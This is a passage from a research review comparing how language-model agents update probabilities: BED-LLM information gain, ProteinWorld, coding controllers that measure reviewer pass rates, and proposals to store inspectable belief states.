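Filbry and colleagues challenge one premise of such systems, which is that language models update too badly to do the job themselves. Besides the near-exact posteriors that models reached in ProteinWorld with reasoning and code, they looked at *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing questions whose answers are expected to be most informative. Its measure is

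expected information gain = current uncertainty − average uncertainty after the answer

If eight animals are equally likely, a question that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, while a question about a single animal yields 0.54 bits. BED-LLM does much of the probability calculation outside the model. Filbry and colleagues had modern reasoning models do the full update instead and found comparable final performance, which is consistent with their view that models may no longer need this outside structure.

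As in ProteinWorld, matching final performance is only weak evidence that the posteriors are accurate. The evidence on the two sides also comes from different kinds of problem.

| Study | Where the likelihoods came from | What updated the posterior | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding controllers | Measured on past programs | Ordinary code | Fixed rules and revision methods |
| ProteinWorld | Stated in the prompt | The model, sometimes with code | Exact posterior |
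| 20 Questions | The model's own judgment | The model | Posterior from its own likelihoods |

ProteinWorld shows that a model can do the calculation when someone supplies the numbers. A coding agent usually doesn't have them. It cannot work out by reasoning alone how often a particular reviewer passes faulty programs. If it guesses 10% when the true rate is 40%, it will be far too confident in a pass, even if its arithmetic is correct. Measuring the rate solves this problem whether the posterior is then computed inside or outside the model.

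The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that moving the calculation into code does not help if the code still relies on bad likelihoods from the model. The controllers avoided this problem by measuring each check against known outcomes. Even so, the controller with a poor estimate of its chances on a second attempt did worse than a policy that used no posterior.

Like Papamarkou and colleagues, Filbry and colleagues recommend storing an explicit set of probabilities, so that an agent stays consistent across conversations and people can inspect what it currently believes. The two groups differ on how to update those probabilities. Filbry and colleagues would let the model revise them by reasoning and running code, while Papamarkou and colleagues would have the coordinating software apply a fixed rule, which takes almost no compute per update and gives the same result every time. Neither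 group has compared the two approaches directly. A direct comparison would give a current reasoning model the same prior, measured pass rates and costs as the coding controller, let it use a code interpreter, and score both on their posteriors as well as their decisions.
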